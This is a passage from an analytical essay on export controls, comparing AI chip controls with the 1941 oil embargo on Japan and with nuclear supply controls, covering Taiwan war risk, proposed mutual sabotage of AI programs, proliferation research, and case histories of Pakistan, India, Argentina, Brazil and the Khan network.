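The AI chip controls are difficult to use in bargaining. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips. A control with that purpose can work without the target's cooperation, but the target can't do anything to satisfy it. The controlling government can use it in bargaining only if it can offer to relax some restrictions in return for specific concessions.

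### Japan and the 1941 oil embargo

The excluded state may also be the one that attacks. If a control will weaken it over time, it can, like Bas and Coe's observer, have a better chance of winning now than later. It may then fight even if it expects to lose. Suppose its chance of winning is 30 percent now and will certainly fall to 10 percent next round, with the other numbers as before. The left side of the condition is 9 × (0.2 − 0.1), or 0.9, and the right side is 0.7 + 0.05, or 0.75. The left side is larger, so the state prefers war to waiting.

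Japan in 1941 is the usual historical example. It had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. American officials then refused to release money for oil, so the freeze became an embargo. Nagano Osami, the chief of the Japanese naval staff, told the emperor that the country's oil stocks would last about two years, or eighteen months in a war. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

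Dale Copeland explains the attack with his theory of trade expectations, set out in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). Dependence on trade makes a state more peaceful if it expects the trade to continue, because war would interrupt it, but more willing to fight if it expects to lose the trade. Copeland argues that Japan's leaders went to war because they expected to lose access to oil and other materials and to grow steadily weaker.

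Some historical evidence suggests that the embargo explains less than this. On July 2, weeks before the freeze, Japanese leaders meeting before the emperor resolved to advance south even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Michael Barnhart's *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987) traces the conflict to a much older campaign by Japanese officers for economic self-sufficiency. Japan was also losing a naval race. Congress had approved an enormous shipbuilding program in 1940, so Japanese planners expected their position to worsen even if the oil kept coming. Finally, Japan had an alternative to war. In November the United States offered to restore trade if Japan withdrew from China and Indochina, but the Japanese army refused to accept those terms.

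Barnhart's history partly supports Copeland, since fear of being cut off led the officers to want self-sufficiency. But it also shows that this fear came long before the embargo. The embargo probably explains the timing of Japan's attack better than its desire for an empire. Two days before the freeze took effect, Roosevelt said publicly that cutting off the oil a year earlier would have led Japan to invade the Dutch East Indies to seize oil there.

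Oil is used up, so the Japanese navy could calculate when its fleet would run out and have to stop. A state that can't buy new technology, such as machine tools or chips, can keep using what it has for years, so it falls behind gradually and at an uncertain rate. It is therefore under much less pressure to attack by a certain date.

### Chips and the risk of an attack on Taiwan

The Japanese example often comes up in discussions of AI chips, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island. The argument that chip denial makes a Chinese attack more likely has four premises:

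1. Advanced AI will greatly affect military and economic power.
2. Controls keep China from using the best chips, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes for American companies.
3. China therefore has less to lose than before if a war destroys TSMC's factories, and the United States has more to lose.
4. China expects to fall further behind, so it does better to fight now than later.

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, argues for the third premise in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (2025). Copeland supplies the fourth in *A World Safe for Commerce* (2024), where he applies his theory to China and warns that severe trade restrictions could make its leaders pessimistic enough to take much greater risks.

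The opposite argument also starts from the premise that AI matters for military power. If it does, denying China the chips keeps its forces weaker and lowers its chance of winning a war. China would also still depend on foreign chips and equipment that a war would cut off. Both effects would make China more likely to wait. Dmitri Alperovitch, in *World on the Brink* (2024), supports chip controls as part of a strategy to deter an invasion, and he wants China to depend on the West more than the West depends on China.

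Alperovitch's argument mainly concerns one part of the condition for preventive war, China's present chance of winning, and Copeland's concerns another, how far that chance will fall. In the numerical example, a state whose chance is about to drop from 30 to 10 percent fights. If a control had already lowered its present chance to 20 percent, the same state would wait, because the remaining drop would no longer exceed the losses from war. A control is therefore most dangerous if it does little to current forces but is certain to weaken future ones. Chip denial fits the first condition better than the second. Missiles and ships already in service don't need the newest AI chips, but nobody knows how much AI will matter militarily or how soon China will make its own chips.

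The third premise is also weaker than it looks, because China would still lose access to other Taiwanese chips and much of its foreign trade. David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations, in *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* (2023), doubts that chips would decide whether China goes to war, because Chinese leaders care about Taiwan mainly for political reasons. If he is right, chip controls only slightly raise or lower the risk of war.

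### Sabotage of a leading AI program

An excluded state that fears a rival's AI program could attack the program instead of starting a war over territory. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, predict that states would do so. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. Their argument runs as follows:

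1. A state that got far ahead in AI might be able to dominate its rivals, or might lose control of its own system and endanger everyone.
2. Rivals would regard either outcome as intolerable.
3. They would notice a bid for dominance in time, through spying and because large data centers are hard to hide.
4. They could stop it with cyberattacks, or by bombing data centers if those failed.
5. States that know this will hold back from such a bid.

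The first two premises describe a very large shift in power. The fourth makes preventive action more likely than in the nuclear cases, because each side loses much less from a cyberattack than from a war. In the earlier example with a 5 percent chance of success per round, the observer tolerated the program when war meant a loss worth 5 percent of the prize for each side. If sabotage reduces that loss to 1 percent, the left side of the condition rises to 0.126 and the right side falls to 0.11, so the observer acts.

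The third premise is the hardest to defend. A state building a nuclear weapon has to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, and observers can treat those steps as warnings. An AI developer may make its most important advance in software, without visibly changing its data centers. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), doubt that rivals would recognize a bid for dominance in time or be confident of stopping it. In Bas and Coe's model, an observer with information this poor is more likely to attack by mistake.

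The fifth premise also requires assurance. A state will hold back only if it expects its rivals to leave its program alone when it does. If sabotage takes few resources and is deniable, rivals may attack the program anyway to slow it down, which gives the leading state more reason to hide its work and hurry.

Chip controls can widen the leader's advantage, which gives an excluded state more to fear. They also leave that state with fewer ways to catch up, which makes sabotage more attractive by comparison. But if the excluded state's program lags far behind, the leader may feel less pressure to hurry, and rivals have less reason to attack if the leader's program moves more slowly.

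## Nuclear programs compared: how much controls delayed them

In the models of war and bargaining, a control matters because it slows a program. Actual nuclear programs can show how often that happens, but there are few of them. About two dozen states have decided to pursue nuclear weapons, and ten have built them.

In 2018 Lisa Langdon Koch, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, published an essay subtitled "How the Global Control of Nuclear Exports Has Slowed Proliferation". Her 2019 article, *Frustration and Delay*, covers the secondary effects of supply controls. Her dissertation and a later book examine why nuclear programs speed up and slow down, which readers need to know to judge whether export controls slowed proliferation.

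### Decisions about pace

Many comparisons of nuclear programs cover only whether a state got the bomb. *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs* (Koch 2014) also covers when governments decided to speed up. Koch separates the pace of a program from its stage, such as having enriched uranium or a working weapon. Governments usually make decisions about pace in secret, and the results may take years to appear.

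Her method is event history analysis, which estimates the chance that something happens to a state in a given year if it hasn't happened yet. In the version she uses, the Cox model, that chance is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline chance after t years, x is some characteristic of the state, and β measures the effect of that characteristic. If β is 0.69, a state with the characteristic is twice as likely to act in any year as a state without it, because exp(0.69) is about 2. The method also uses cases in which the event never happened, such as failed programs, which an average of completion times leaves out.

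Koch covers every country from 1939 on. She finds that states are most likely to start a program if they have a nuclear rival or have already run a reactor. Once a program exists, domestic institutions matter more. Governments are more likely to speed up a program if they have independent nuclear agencies, and less likely to if civilian control over the military is weak.

Koch (2023), in *Nuclear Decisions*, attributes these patterns to what leaders know. Few leaders understand nuclear science when they take office, so they rely on scientists and officers who have interests of their own. In Japan, for example, Tojo Hideki started the wartime program in 1940 as army minister and pushed for faster work as prime minister, after the defeat at Midway in 1942. But the army and navy ran separate, poorly funded projects, and their scientists reported that a bomb would take too long to build. Both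 services gave up in the summer of 1945, weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima.

The political scientist Jacques Hymans blames slow programs on leaders who meddle in their scientists' work. Koch replies that most governments were not racing for a bomb. Some may not have wanted one yet. Volpe (2015), in *Proliferation Persuasion*, observes that only a handful of states have acquired the technology to make nuclear explosive material, and that most of them have delayed building weapons or never built any. Attributing all of a program's slowness to controls therefore overstates how much they delayed it.

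In India's case, it is hard to separate the effect of controls from other causes of delay. India's program slowed in the mid-to-late 1970s, although China and Pakistan were making progress on theirs. Suppliers were tightening their controls at the time in response to India's 1974 test, but Morarji Desai, who opposed nuclear weapons, also became prime minister in 1977.

A government can decide to slow its program because of controls, for example if they have made foreign parts too expensive. To tell whether controls led to the decision, researchers would need to know the government's reasons, which are often secret or mixed. Koch reports that Pakistan slowed its program in 1989 because its leaders thought they had enough to deter an attack, and possibly also to reassure the United States, which was pressing them to stop.

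### Where to start and stop the clock

Even the length of a program is difficult to measure, because it depends on what counts as the start and the finish. Koch dates Pakistan's decision to start a weapons program to 1972, seven years after its first reactor began operating, and finds that Pakistan decided to speed the program up in 1975 and again in 1977. The table uses her dates to show how many years Pakistan took under different definitions of start and finish.

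| Finish | From first reactor (1965) | From decision to start (1972) | From second speed-up (1977) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium (1983) | 18 | 11 | 6 |
| Test without a nuclear explosion (1983) | 18 | 11 | 6 |
| Weapon that aircraft can deliver (1986) | 21 | 14 | 9 |
| Explosive tests (1998) | 33 | 26 | 21 |

A researcher could defend several of these measures. But if one counted Pakistan's program as finished when it tested explosives and an earlier program as finished when it had its first usable weapon, the different definitions alone would make it look as if controls had caused a delay of many years.

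The dates of decisions are even less certain than those of tests. Koch's book includes a 1942 Soviet decision to accelerate its nuclear program, based on two secondary works that leave room for doubt. An error of a year or two matters little for a program that ran for decades, unless the question is whether the program slowed before or after a control took effect.

### Programs before and after the controls

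In her book, Koch divides the nuclear age into three periods. Until 1964, states faced few outside constraints on developing nuclear weapons. The constraints grew from 1965 to 1974 and have been heaviest since 1975, when the main suppliers began meeting in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). If controls delay programs, later programs should have taken longer.

Some later nuclear programs took longer than the earlier ones. Britain, France and China each took between five and ten years from the decision to build a bomb to the first test. Pakistan took 11 years to test a bomb design without a nuclear explosion and 14 to have a weapon that aircraft could deliver. North Korea worked for more than two decades before its first test in 2006. South Africa, the exception, approved work on a nuclear explosive in 1974 and had its first device about five years later, using uranium it had enriched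 itself.

Three successes are too few to give a reliable average. The first nuclear powers were also mostly large industrial countries with strong scientific establishments, while Pakistan and North Korea were poor and would probably have taken longer even without controls. But far more information about nuclear weapons was public by the time these two started, which should have made their work easier.

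Other constraints grew alongside supply controls. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970. Miller dates the success of American nonproliferation sanctions from the late 1970s, almost exactly when the suppliers began to coordinate. A comparison of programs before and after 1975 therefore measures the combined effect of the treaty, sanctions and controls. Kaplow, in *The Past and Future of Nuclear Proliferation*, adds that states' reasons for seeking nuclear weapons and their methods have changed over time. If so, evidence from the 1950s may be of little use for understanding programs of the 1990s.

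There have been too few nuclear programs for statistical tests to reliably detect even a large effect of controls. Suppose controls halve a program's annual chance of success, from 10 to 5 percent. Two dozen programs of about eight years each would give roughly 200 program-years. If half of those were under controls, researchers would expect ten successes without controls and five with them. A standard significance test would detect a difference of that size only about a quarter of the time. A study that finds no effect of controls is therefore weak evidence that they have none.

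### What a delay is worth

Controls that only slow a nuclear program can still prevent a weapon, because the delay gives the state more time to cancel the program. A new leader may not want the weapon, the threat that motivated it may recede, or the money may run out.

Suppose a government has a 5 percent chance each year of giving up its program for such reasons. A program that needs six years then has a 74 percent chance of finishing. If a control doubles the time to twelve years, the chance falls to 54 percent. The same delay has less effect when the government is less likely to give up. If the annual chance of giving up is 1 percent, the delay lowers the chance of finishing from 94 to 89 percent.

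Some of the nuclear programs Koch studied ended or shrank without an obvious improvement in the country's security. Brazil gave up its pursuit of nuclear weapons although its security had changed little, if at all, and South Africa cut back its program twice, well before the Soviet Union collapsed. Governments can evidently change their minds even when the original threat remains. But with extra time, a leader who wants the weapon more can also come to power, as happened in Japan in 1941.

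The calculation assumes that the control doesn't affect the government's determination. If officials treat foreign refusals as an insult or as proof that they need their own deterrent, the annual chance of giving up might fall from 5 to 2 percent. A twelve-year program would then have a 78 percent chance of finishing, slightly higher than the six-year program's chance without a control. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a fairly small increase in determination can cancel the benefit of a long delay.

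### Sensitive assistance

Another way to estimate the effect of denial is to look at states that got help, as the political scientist Matthew Kroenig did in *Importing the Bomb* (2009). He defines sensitive nuclear assistance as helping a state design or build a weapon, supplying it with a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helping it build plants to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. He recorded such assistance between states in the second half of the twentieth century and used event history models to compare states that received it with states that did not.

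He found that recipients were significantly more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He argues that assistance lets a state skip design stages, learn tacit knowledge from more experienced scientists, save money and attract less outside scrutiny.

The effect looks large in the raw numbers. Of about a dozen recipients in the data, China, Israel and Pakistan had built weapons by 2000. That is about a quarter, compared with about 3 percent of other states. But the estimate for recipients is based on only three successes. Even if the recipients were a random sample, a 95 percent confidence interval for their success rate would run from about 5 to 57 percent.

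The states that received assistance were also far from a random sample, because states that badly want a bomb are more likely to seek help. In a hypothetical world, 20 states are determined to get nuclear weapons and 100 are not. Ten of the determined states and five of the others receive assistance. Forty percent of the determined states succeed, with or without assistance, and none of the others do. Recipients then succeed in 4 of 15 cases, or 27 percent, and the rest in 4 of 105, or 4 percent, so assistance appears to multiply the chance of success by seven even though it has no effect.

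Kroenig's models adjust for differences such as industrial capacity and security threats, which should remove some of this bias, but they can't fully adjust for determination, because leaders conceal it. Comparing only states with active programs would help, but would leave even fewer cases. Alexander Montgomery, another political scientist, argues in *Stop Helping Me* (2013) that foreign assistance can even slow a program if its managers neglect their own scientists and can't absorb what they receive.

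If Kroenig is right, states that can't get such help should be less likely to succeed. Export licensing wouldn't necessarily have kept them from getting it, though. Licensing can stop a company from selling against its government's wishes, but not a government that chooses to help, as France did with Israel and the Soviet Union did with China. The Carnegie Endowment's (2010) summary of a talk by Kroenig described governments as especially worrying suppliers because they have the resources and expertise to undermine export controls.

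Withdrawing assistance also differs from never giving it. The Soviet Union refused in 1959 to deliver a sample bomb it had promised China, and recalled its specialists the next year. By then China had already received training, designs and part of an enrichment plant, and it still tested a weapon in 1964.

### Civilian assistance

Kroenig's definition leaves out ordinary reactors, fuel and training, which make up most nuclear trade. Matthew Fuhrmann argues in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that this trade is dangerous too. He analyzed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, and found that states that received civilian assistance were more likely to start a weapons program and to complete one, especially if they also faced security threats.

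Civilian nuclear projects train engineers and supply equipment that a weapons program can use. A government that already has both can build a weapon more cheaply and may be more tempted to do so. India's 1974 nuclear device contained plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Consistent with this, Koch found that states with reactor experience are more likely to start weapons programs.

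Neither result shows whether the assistance or the ambition for a weapon came first. A government that quietly wants a weapon has good reason to sign agreements for civilian reactors before it formally starts a weapons program. Researchers who date the program from the formal decision will conclude that the assistance led to the ambition. Agreements are also a rough measure of assistance, since one may cover a training course and another a complete power plant.

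The first published replies to Fuhrmann appeared in a 2010 exchange in *International Security*, the journal that had published his article. Kroenig, one of his critics, attributes the danger to sensitive assistance rather than to civilian cooperation in general. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, found that states were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if they had received international technical assistance related to the nuclear fuel cycle. This finding fits Kroenig's emphasis on the type of technology, but it also supports Fuhrmann's point that officially peaceful help can be risky.

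Miller (2017, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*) accepts that energy programs make a state more technically able to build weapons, but argues that they also restrain it politically. Outsiders are more likely to notice a secret weapons effort in a country with a visible nuclear industry. Sanctions would also hurt that country more, because its power plants depend on foreign fuel and parts. He found that states with energy programs were not significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

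The two studies measure different things, which makes them easier to reconcile. Many states signed cooperation agreements but never built a power plant, so they would have gained some expertise without the dependence that Miller thinks restrains a government. In his view, a control on power reactors could remove a source of restraint and knowledge, while a control on enrichment plants would remove little restraint.

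Each of these studies adjusts for several other differences between states, despite having few cases to work with. A common rule of thumb calls for about ten events per variable in an event history model, and only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons. Mark Bell, in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016), tested many proposed causes of proliferation and found that few predicted it reliably. Estimates of how much assistance raises the risk of proliferation are therefore less certain than their reported margins of error suggest.

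### When suppliers act as a cartel

Eliza Gheorghe argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) that the number of nuclear states depends on competition among suppliers and on whether great powers can restrain it. Without a cartel, more suppliers means more competition, and buyers can play suppliers against one another to get sensitive technology. The great powers try to block dangerous sales.

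A small example shows the incentive to sell. Suppose five suppliers can each sell a plant for separating plutonium. The seller earns 100, but the sale does 30 worth of harm to the security of each of the five. The total harm of 150 exceeds the seller's earnings, so they would be better off agreeing to refuse. Yet a single supplier still gains 70 by selling, after subtracting the harm to itself. If it expects a competitor to make the sale otherwise, it gains 100 by selling first, because it would suffer the harm of 30 anyway.

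A great power can stop the sale by threatening the supplier with a penalty larger than its gain. The penalty must exceed 70 if the other suppliers are holding back and 100 if they are not. Restraint by some suppliers therefore lowers the penalty needed to restrain the rest, and a single defector raises it.

In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil reactors together with enrichment and reprocessing technology that American firms could not offer. The Arms Control Association's *The Road Ahead for Export Controls* describes how Argentina and Brazil gave lucrative contracts to suppliers that, unlike Canada and the United States, did not require inspection of all the buyer's nuclear facilities. American pressure worked better on South Korea, which gave up its purchase of a French reprocessing plant in 1976. South Korea depended on the United States for its defense, so Washington could threaten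 it with a much larger penalty than it could Brazil.

Gheorghe expects great powers to be best at blocking sales when one of them dominates and worst when there are several. He also expects rivalry between them to weaken their efforts. The Cold War record only partly supports the claim about rivalry, because the two superpowers evidently could keep a cartel together when both feared the same buyers. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) reports that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in the Nuclear Suppliers Group without interruption, and that their political conflict never threatened its effectiveness. CISSM (2023), a security studies center at the University of Maryland, notes that they cooperated against proliferation, especially among their allies, while competing intensely in their own arsenals. It judges this cooperation more stable and successful than efforts to deny conventional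 technology.

The dates raise further problems for Gheorghe's theory. Since 1945 the distribution of power has clearly changed only once, when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. The suppliers extended their controls to dual-use goods soon afterward, so it is hard to tell whether American dominance or better controls made proliferation rarer. North Korea also built its weapons during the years of American dominance, when proliferation should have been least likely under the theory.

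A cartel also can't withhold what a state can make for itself. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), the scholar R. Scott Kemp thinks policymakers rely too much on limiting market access, since states can build centrifuges at home.

### Supply as an inducement

Suppliers can also use nuclear technology as a reward. Rebecca Davis Gibbons argues in *Supply to Deny* that research on the dangers of assistance has overshadowed this use. After India's 1974 test, most major suppliers made assistance conditional on joining nonproliferation agreements. In case studies of governments' decisions, Gibbons finds that offers of nuclear technology helped persuade states to join these agreements, especially the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

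Egypt is one example that fits her argument. It signed the treaty in 1968 but did not ratify it until 1981, when it wanted to buy power reactors from Western suppliers. If those suppliers had refused all nuclear trade with Egypt, they would have had nothing to offer in return for ratification.

However, a state could join an agreement without giving up a weapon. One that never intended to build a weapon could collect the reward for promising not to. North Korea joined in 1985 after the Soviet Union promised it reactors, and later built a bomb anyway. Even there, membership was somewhat useful, because it brought inspectors in 1992 who found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium. Case studies of decisions to join are good evidence that governments wanted the technology, but weaker evidence that the offers prevented nuclear weapons, since nobody knows which members would otherwise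 have built them.

*The Right Tool* (2021) compares inducements with coercion across many cases. It finds that offers of lasting cooperation are the most likely to succeed and that some of the most prominent coercive policies are the most likely to backfire, though not every reward or threat fits this pattern. The findings hold after adjusting for other influences on proliferation, but some selection bias probably remains because governments tend to use coercion on the states they consider most determined.

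Competition among suppliers weakens conditional supply, just as it weakens denial. A state has little reason to join the treaty in return for reactors if it can buy them without joining. Argentina and Brazil could buy reactors without joining in the 1970s, and Argentina stayed outside the treaty until 1995 and Brazil until 1998.

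## Nuclear case histories: home-built centrifuges and new suppliers

Histories of individual nuclear programs give some idea of how much excluded states could make for themselves. They can also show whether a state began work on a replacement before or after its suppliers refused to supply it, which comparisons of many states usually cannot.

### What a gas centrifuge does

Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238. Less than 1 percent is uranium-235, a slightly lighter kind that can sustain a nuclear explosion. A gas centrifuge spins uranium in the form of a gas, which drives the heavier kind outward and leaves the gas near the center slightly richer in the lighter kind. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant passes it through many. The same plant can enrich uranium a little for power reactors or a lot for weapons.

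The first enrichment plants did not use centrifuges and were enormous. A centrifuge plant can be small, needs little electricity and gives off almost nothing detectable from a distance. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, tells the centrifuge's history in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014). In 1960 the US government persuaded other Western countries to keep their centrifuge research secret, but it had already published most of the basic information. Within a decade, nine countries had successful programs.

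### Kemp's argument that controls no longer prevent enrichment

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly every state can now build a simple centrifuge without foreign help or controlled imports. The design dates from the 1960s, and ordinary manufacturing has improved enough since then that building one no longer requires the best engineers. According to Nextgov, he counts 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with few people and modest technical means.

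Some American officials had reason to expect this early on. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, has published a study from that period by Union Carbide, a US government contractor. According to the Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, the company concluded that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant for weapons, though it would need help from more experienced countries to do so quickly.

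Kemp's evidence comes from about twenty programs. In his chapter, those that worked without foreign help took 25 months on average to develop a basic centrifuge ready for mass production. The early American and British programs each took about 15 months, with no more than 15 technical staff. Australia's program was the slowest, at almost six years, but never had more than six people.

These times end with a design that a factory could produce, so they leave out building the plant, running it and making a weapon. Many of the programs were also in industrial countries, such as Sweden and Italy, and the average covers only completed designs, which leaves out teams that gave up. Iran took far longer. It started around 1985 but, according to Braun and Chyba's *Proliferation Rings* (2004), began testing a group of ten linked centrifuges only in August 2003. Kemp thinks that Iran lost time by adopting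 a difficult design from the black market. War, changes in political priorities and export controls may also have slowed it. We should therefore read Kemp's average as the time a competent team needs if its government supports it steadily.

Kemp doesn't want to abolish the controls, as Jenkins stresses in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*. Jenkins is a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. He notes that controls force a state to develop its own machines and spend time fixing their faults. Kemp also accepts that controls make it harder to build more advanced centrifuges or to pursue a bomb without centrifuges. His argument is therefore compatible with Koch's finding that controls slowed programs.

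Finally, in *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview about the article, he concedes that barriers to technology can worsen a state's political and bureaucratic weaknesses, which he blames for the failure of Libya's program and possibly Iraq's. A well-organized program can make what it cannot import, but a disorganized one may be unable to do so even if the item is fairly simple. Controls may therefore work best against states that would have struggled anyway.

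### Pakistan: what suppliers withheld and what replaced it

Pakistan's leaders decided to build a weapon in 1972, before suppliers had refused them anything important. India's nuclear test in 1974 gave Pakistan more reason to hurry and led suppliers to tighten their controls. Pakistan's efforts after the test may therefore have been a response to it as much as to suppliers' refusals.

The French government agreed in 1976 to let Pakistan buy a plant for separating plutonium. By then Pakistan had also started on enrichment. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked for a contractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He stole centrifuge designs and lists of suppliers and returned to Pakistan in 1975. According to Stewart, France told Pakistan in March 1977 that it would cancel the plutonium plant. The cancellation left enrichment as Pakistan's only quick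 route to a bomb, but it can't have caused the enrichment program, which was already two years old.

The table shows three of the main refusals and how long Pakistan took to replace what it had lost. The date for enriched uranium is a range because Koch gives 1983 and Braun and Chyba give 1985–86.

| Withheld item | Refusal | Replacement | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel for a Canadian-built power reactor | Canada, 1976 | Home-made fuel, about 1980 | 4 |
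| Plant for separating plutonium | France, 1977 | Weapons-grade uranium from centrifuges, 1983–86 | 6 to 9 |
| More F-16 aircraft, which could be adapted to carry nuclear weapons | United States, 1990 | Missile of North Korean design, tested in 1998 | 7½ |

Pakistan ran its own enrichment program but relied on foreign equipment. Braun and Chyba report that between 1977 and 1980 Pakistan acquired an entire West German plant for turning uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. By 1976, British officials knew about uncontrolled goods that included inverters, electrical equipment with many civilian uses. They worried about harming normal trade and did not settle on controls until late 1978. According to Stewart, Pakistan had working centrifuges by the end of that year.

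Pakistan still needed at least five more years to produce weapons-grade uranium. Controls could have caused much of that delay, because British and American officials were pressing manufacturers to stop their sales. But Kemp, in Sokolski's volume, blames the stolen design. It was for an advanced machine that was hard to make, and it lacked important manufacturing instructions. He thinks Pakistan would probably have progressed faster with a simple centrifuge of its own. Both explanations fit the dates, and both may be partly right.

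The Carnegie Endowment says that China gave Pakistan a bomb design, help with enrichment and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs, although Braun and Chyba cite an American official who called the uranium transfer unconfirmed. The timeline of Pakistan's nuclear program therefore does not show how long an excluded state would take without outside help.

The controls probably delayed Pakistan's production of plutonium more than its production of enriched uranium. Pakistan had no large source of plutonium outside international inspection until 1998, 21 years after the French cancellation, when a reactor built with Chinese support started up at Khushab. This delay is consistent with Kemp's concession about other routes to a bomb, though Pakistan had less need for plutonium once its centrifuges worked.

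Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired brigadier who helped oversee Pakistan's arsenal, argues in *Eating Grass* (2012) that foreign refusals strengthened the resolve of the country's officials and scientists. He may well be right, but the government had committed itself to a weapon before the refusals, and Khan, as a former official, has reason to present the program as a triumph over foreign obstruction.

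### Did refusal start other home programs?

India had wanted to be self-reliant in nuclear technology since the 1940s and had separated plutonium in its own plant by the mid-1960s. Canada ended its assistance after India's 1974 nuclear test, leaving a power reactor in Rajasthan unfinished. Indian engineers completed it, and it entered regular service in 1981. The United States later stopped supplying fuel for two reactors it had sold India at Tarapur, and France took over in 1982. Canada's withdrawal forced India to take on work it had expected to leave to foreigners for longer, although India's home program predated both refusals.

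That work went slowly. Indian planners wanted 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000, but the country had only about 2,700 by then. The physicist M. V. Ramana, in *The Power of Promise* (2012), attributes much of India's poor record to its own nuclear establishment, so the refusals explain only part of the shortfall. The refusals also affected India's electricity program more than its weapons program. The research reactor that had produced the plutonium for the 1974 device kept running, and India completed a larger one of its own in 1985. India was also less self-reliant than it appeared. Gary Milhollin, an American lawyer who investigated nuclear exports, calculated in 1986 that India could not have made enough heavy water for its new reactors and must have secretly imported some.

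In Argentina, the start of enrichment work coincided more closely with the loss of foreign supply. A 1978 US law made nuclear exports conditional on inspection of all the buyer's nuclear facilities. Argentina refused and lost its American supply of enriched uranium for research reactors. Also in 1978, it secretly began building an enrichment plant that used an older method than the centrifuge, and it announced the plant in November 1983. Argentine officials said that the American refusal had left them no choice.

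The refusal may have determined when Argentina built the plant, but it doesn't fully explain why. Argentina's power reactors ran on natural uranium, so it needed only small amounts of enriched fuel. It was also competing with Brazil, which had bought enrichment technology from West Germany in 1975. Jacques Hymans, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), argues that Argentina's leaders wanted national independence in nuclear technology and never sought a bomb. On that view, the refusal helped them justify a project they already wanted.

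Brazil's interest in centrifuges long predated the controls of the 1970s. According to the National Security Archive, Brazilian scientists tried to buy some in West Germany in 1954, but the American occupation authorities refused. Twenty years later the United States was turning away new orders for enriched uranium because it expected a shortage, which gave Brazil a reason to look for another supplier. Brazil's 1975 agreement with West Germany excluded centrifuges because the Dutch government, a partner in Urenco, objected. Brazil instead received an unproven enrichment method, which worked poorly.

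The Brazilian navy started a secret centrifuge program in 1979, and the government announced its success in 1987. In this case, suppliers' refusal to provide the better technology probably did help cause the program, though the navy also wanted fuel for a nuclear submarine. The refusal had a drawback for the suppliers too, because the plant from West Germany came with inspections and the navy's program did not.

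South Africa announced its own enrichment method in 1970 and began building a plant soon afterward. The United States did not cut off fuel for South Africa's research reactor until the mid-1970s, so the cutoff can't have caused the enrichment program. South African leaders may have expected to become more isolated, which would make this an example of building in anticipation of a cutoff. The cutoff did cause inconvenience. South Africa ran the reactor at reduced power to save fuel until 1981, when it could make its own using the plant that also produced uranium for its bombs.

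In all four countries, the government or its scientists wanted a domestic industry before the refusals. A cutoff could still change the timing, and in Brazil and Argentina it helped persuade the government to build outside international inspection. These cases are not representative, because histories of home-built enrichment rarely include the many countries that accepted the suppliers' conditions or gave up a project.

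### How excluded states became suppliers

Braun and Chyba use the term "proliferation rings" for networks of developing countries that trade nuclear and missile technology among themselves. They describe one ring for missiles, centered on North Korea, and another for enrichment, centered on Pakistan. Members fill the gaps in one another's programs, so they depend less on established suppliers, and export controls lose much of their effect.

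A control can help create such a supplier because an excluded state has to pay for designs, workshops and secret purchasing channels to meet its own needs. Selling to others afterward costs it little extra, and it belongs to no supplier group that would forbid the sale. Pakistan's enrichment laboratory also had old equipment to spare, because it had changed to a better centrifuge by 1995. An associate of Khan's admitted selling two containers of surplus parts to Iran in 1994 and 1995 for $3 million.

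An excluded state may also have to trade technology for things that others won't sell it. After the United States stopped the F-16 deliveries in 1990, it pressed China to limit its missile sales. Pakistan, short of foreign currency, turned to North Korea for missiles and reportedly gave it centrifuge technology in exchange. If this account is right, controls on one technology helped another to spread. However, the evidence comes largely from unnamed officials, and Braun and Chyba can date the deal only to between 1993 and 1997.

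Khan's network went further with Libya, offering it a nearly complete enrichment plant for about $100 million and also selling it a bomb design. A Malaysian factory made parts, and a businessman in Dubai handled shipping and money. Several of the engineers were former European colleagues of Khan's who had worked for Urenco's suppliers. Their involvement suggests that the network arose partly from weak enforcement in countries that already had controls.

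Not all the important new sellers were excluded states. Ellis explains Russia's sales mainly by its need for money and its wish for influence. Khan also profited personally. Controls helped create demand for his services and gave him his first experience of evasion, but his network might have existed without them.

### Whether the new suppliers made up for the delay

Braun and Chyba feared that the rings would greatly speed up weapons programs. They cited a CIA estimate that North Korea had begun developing a centrifuge plant in 2000 and could have it fully working by mid-decade, in about half the time other developing countries had needed. North Korea first showed a plant to American visitors in November 2010, but it may have had others earlier, so that date does not show whether the estimate was wrong.

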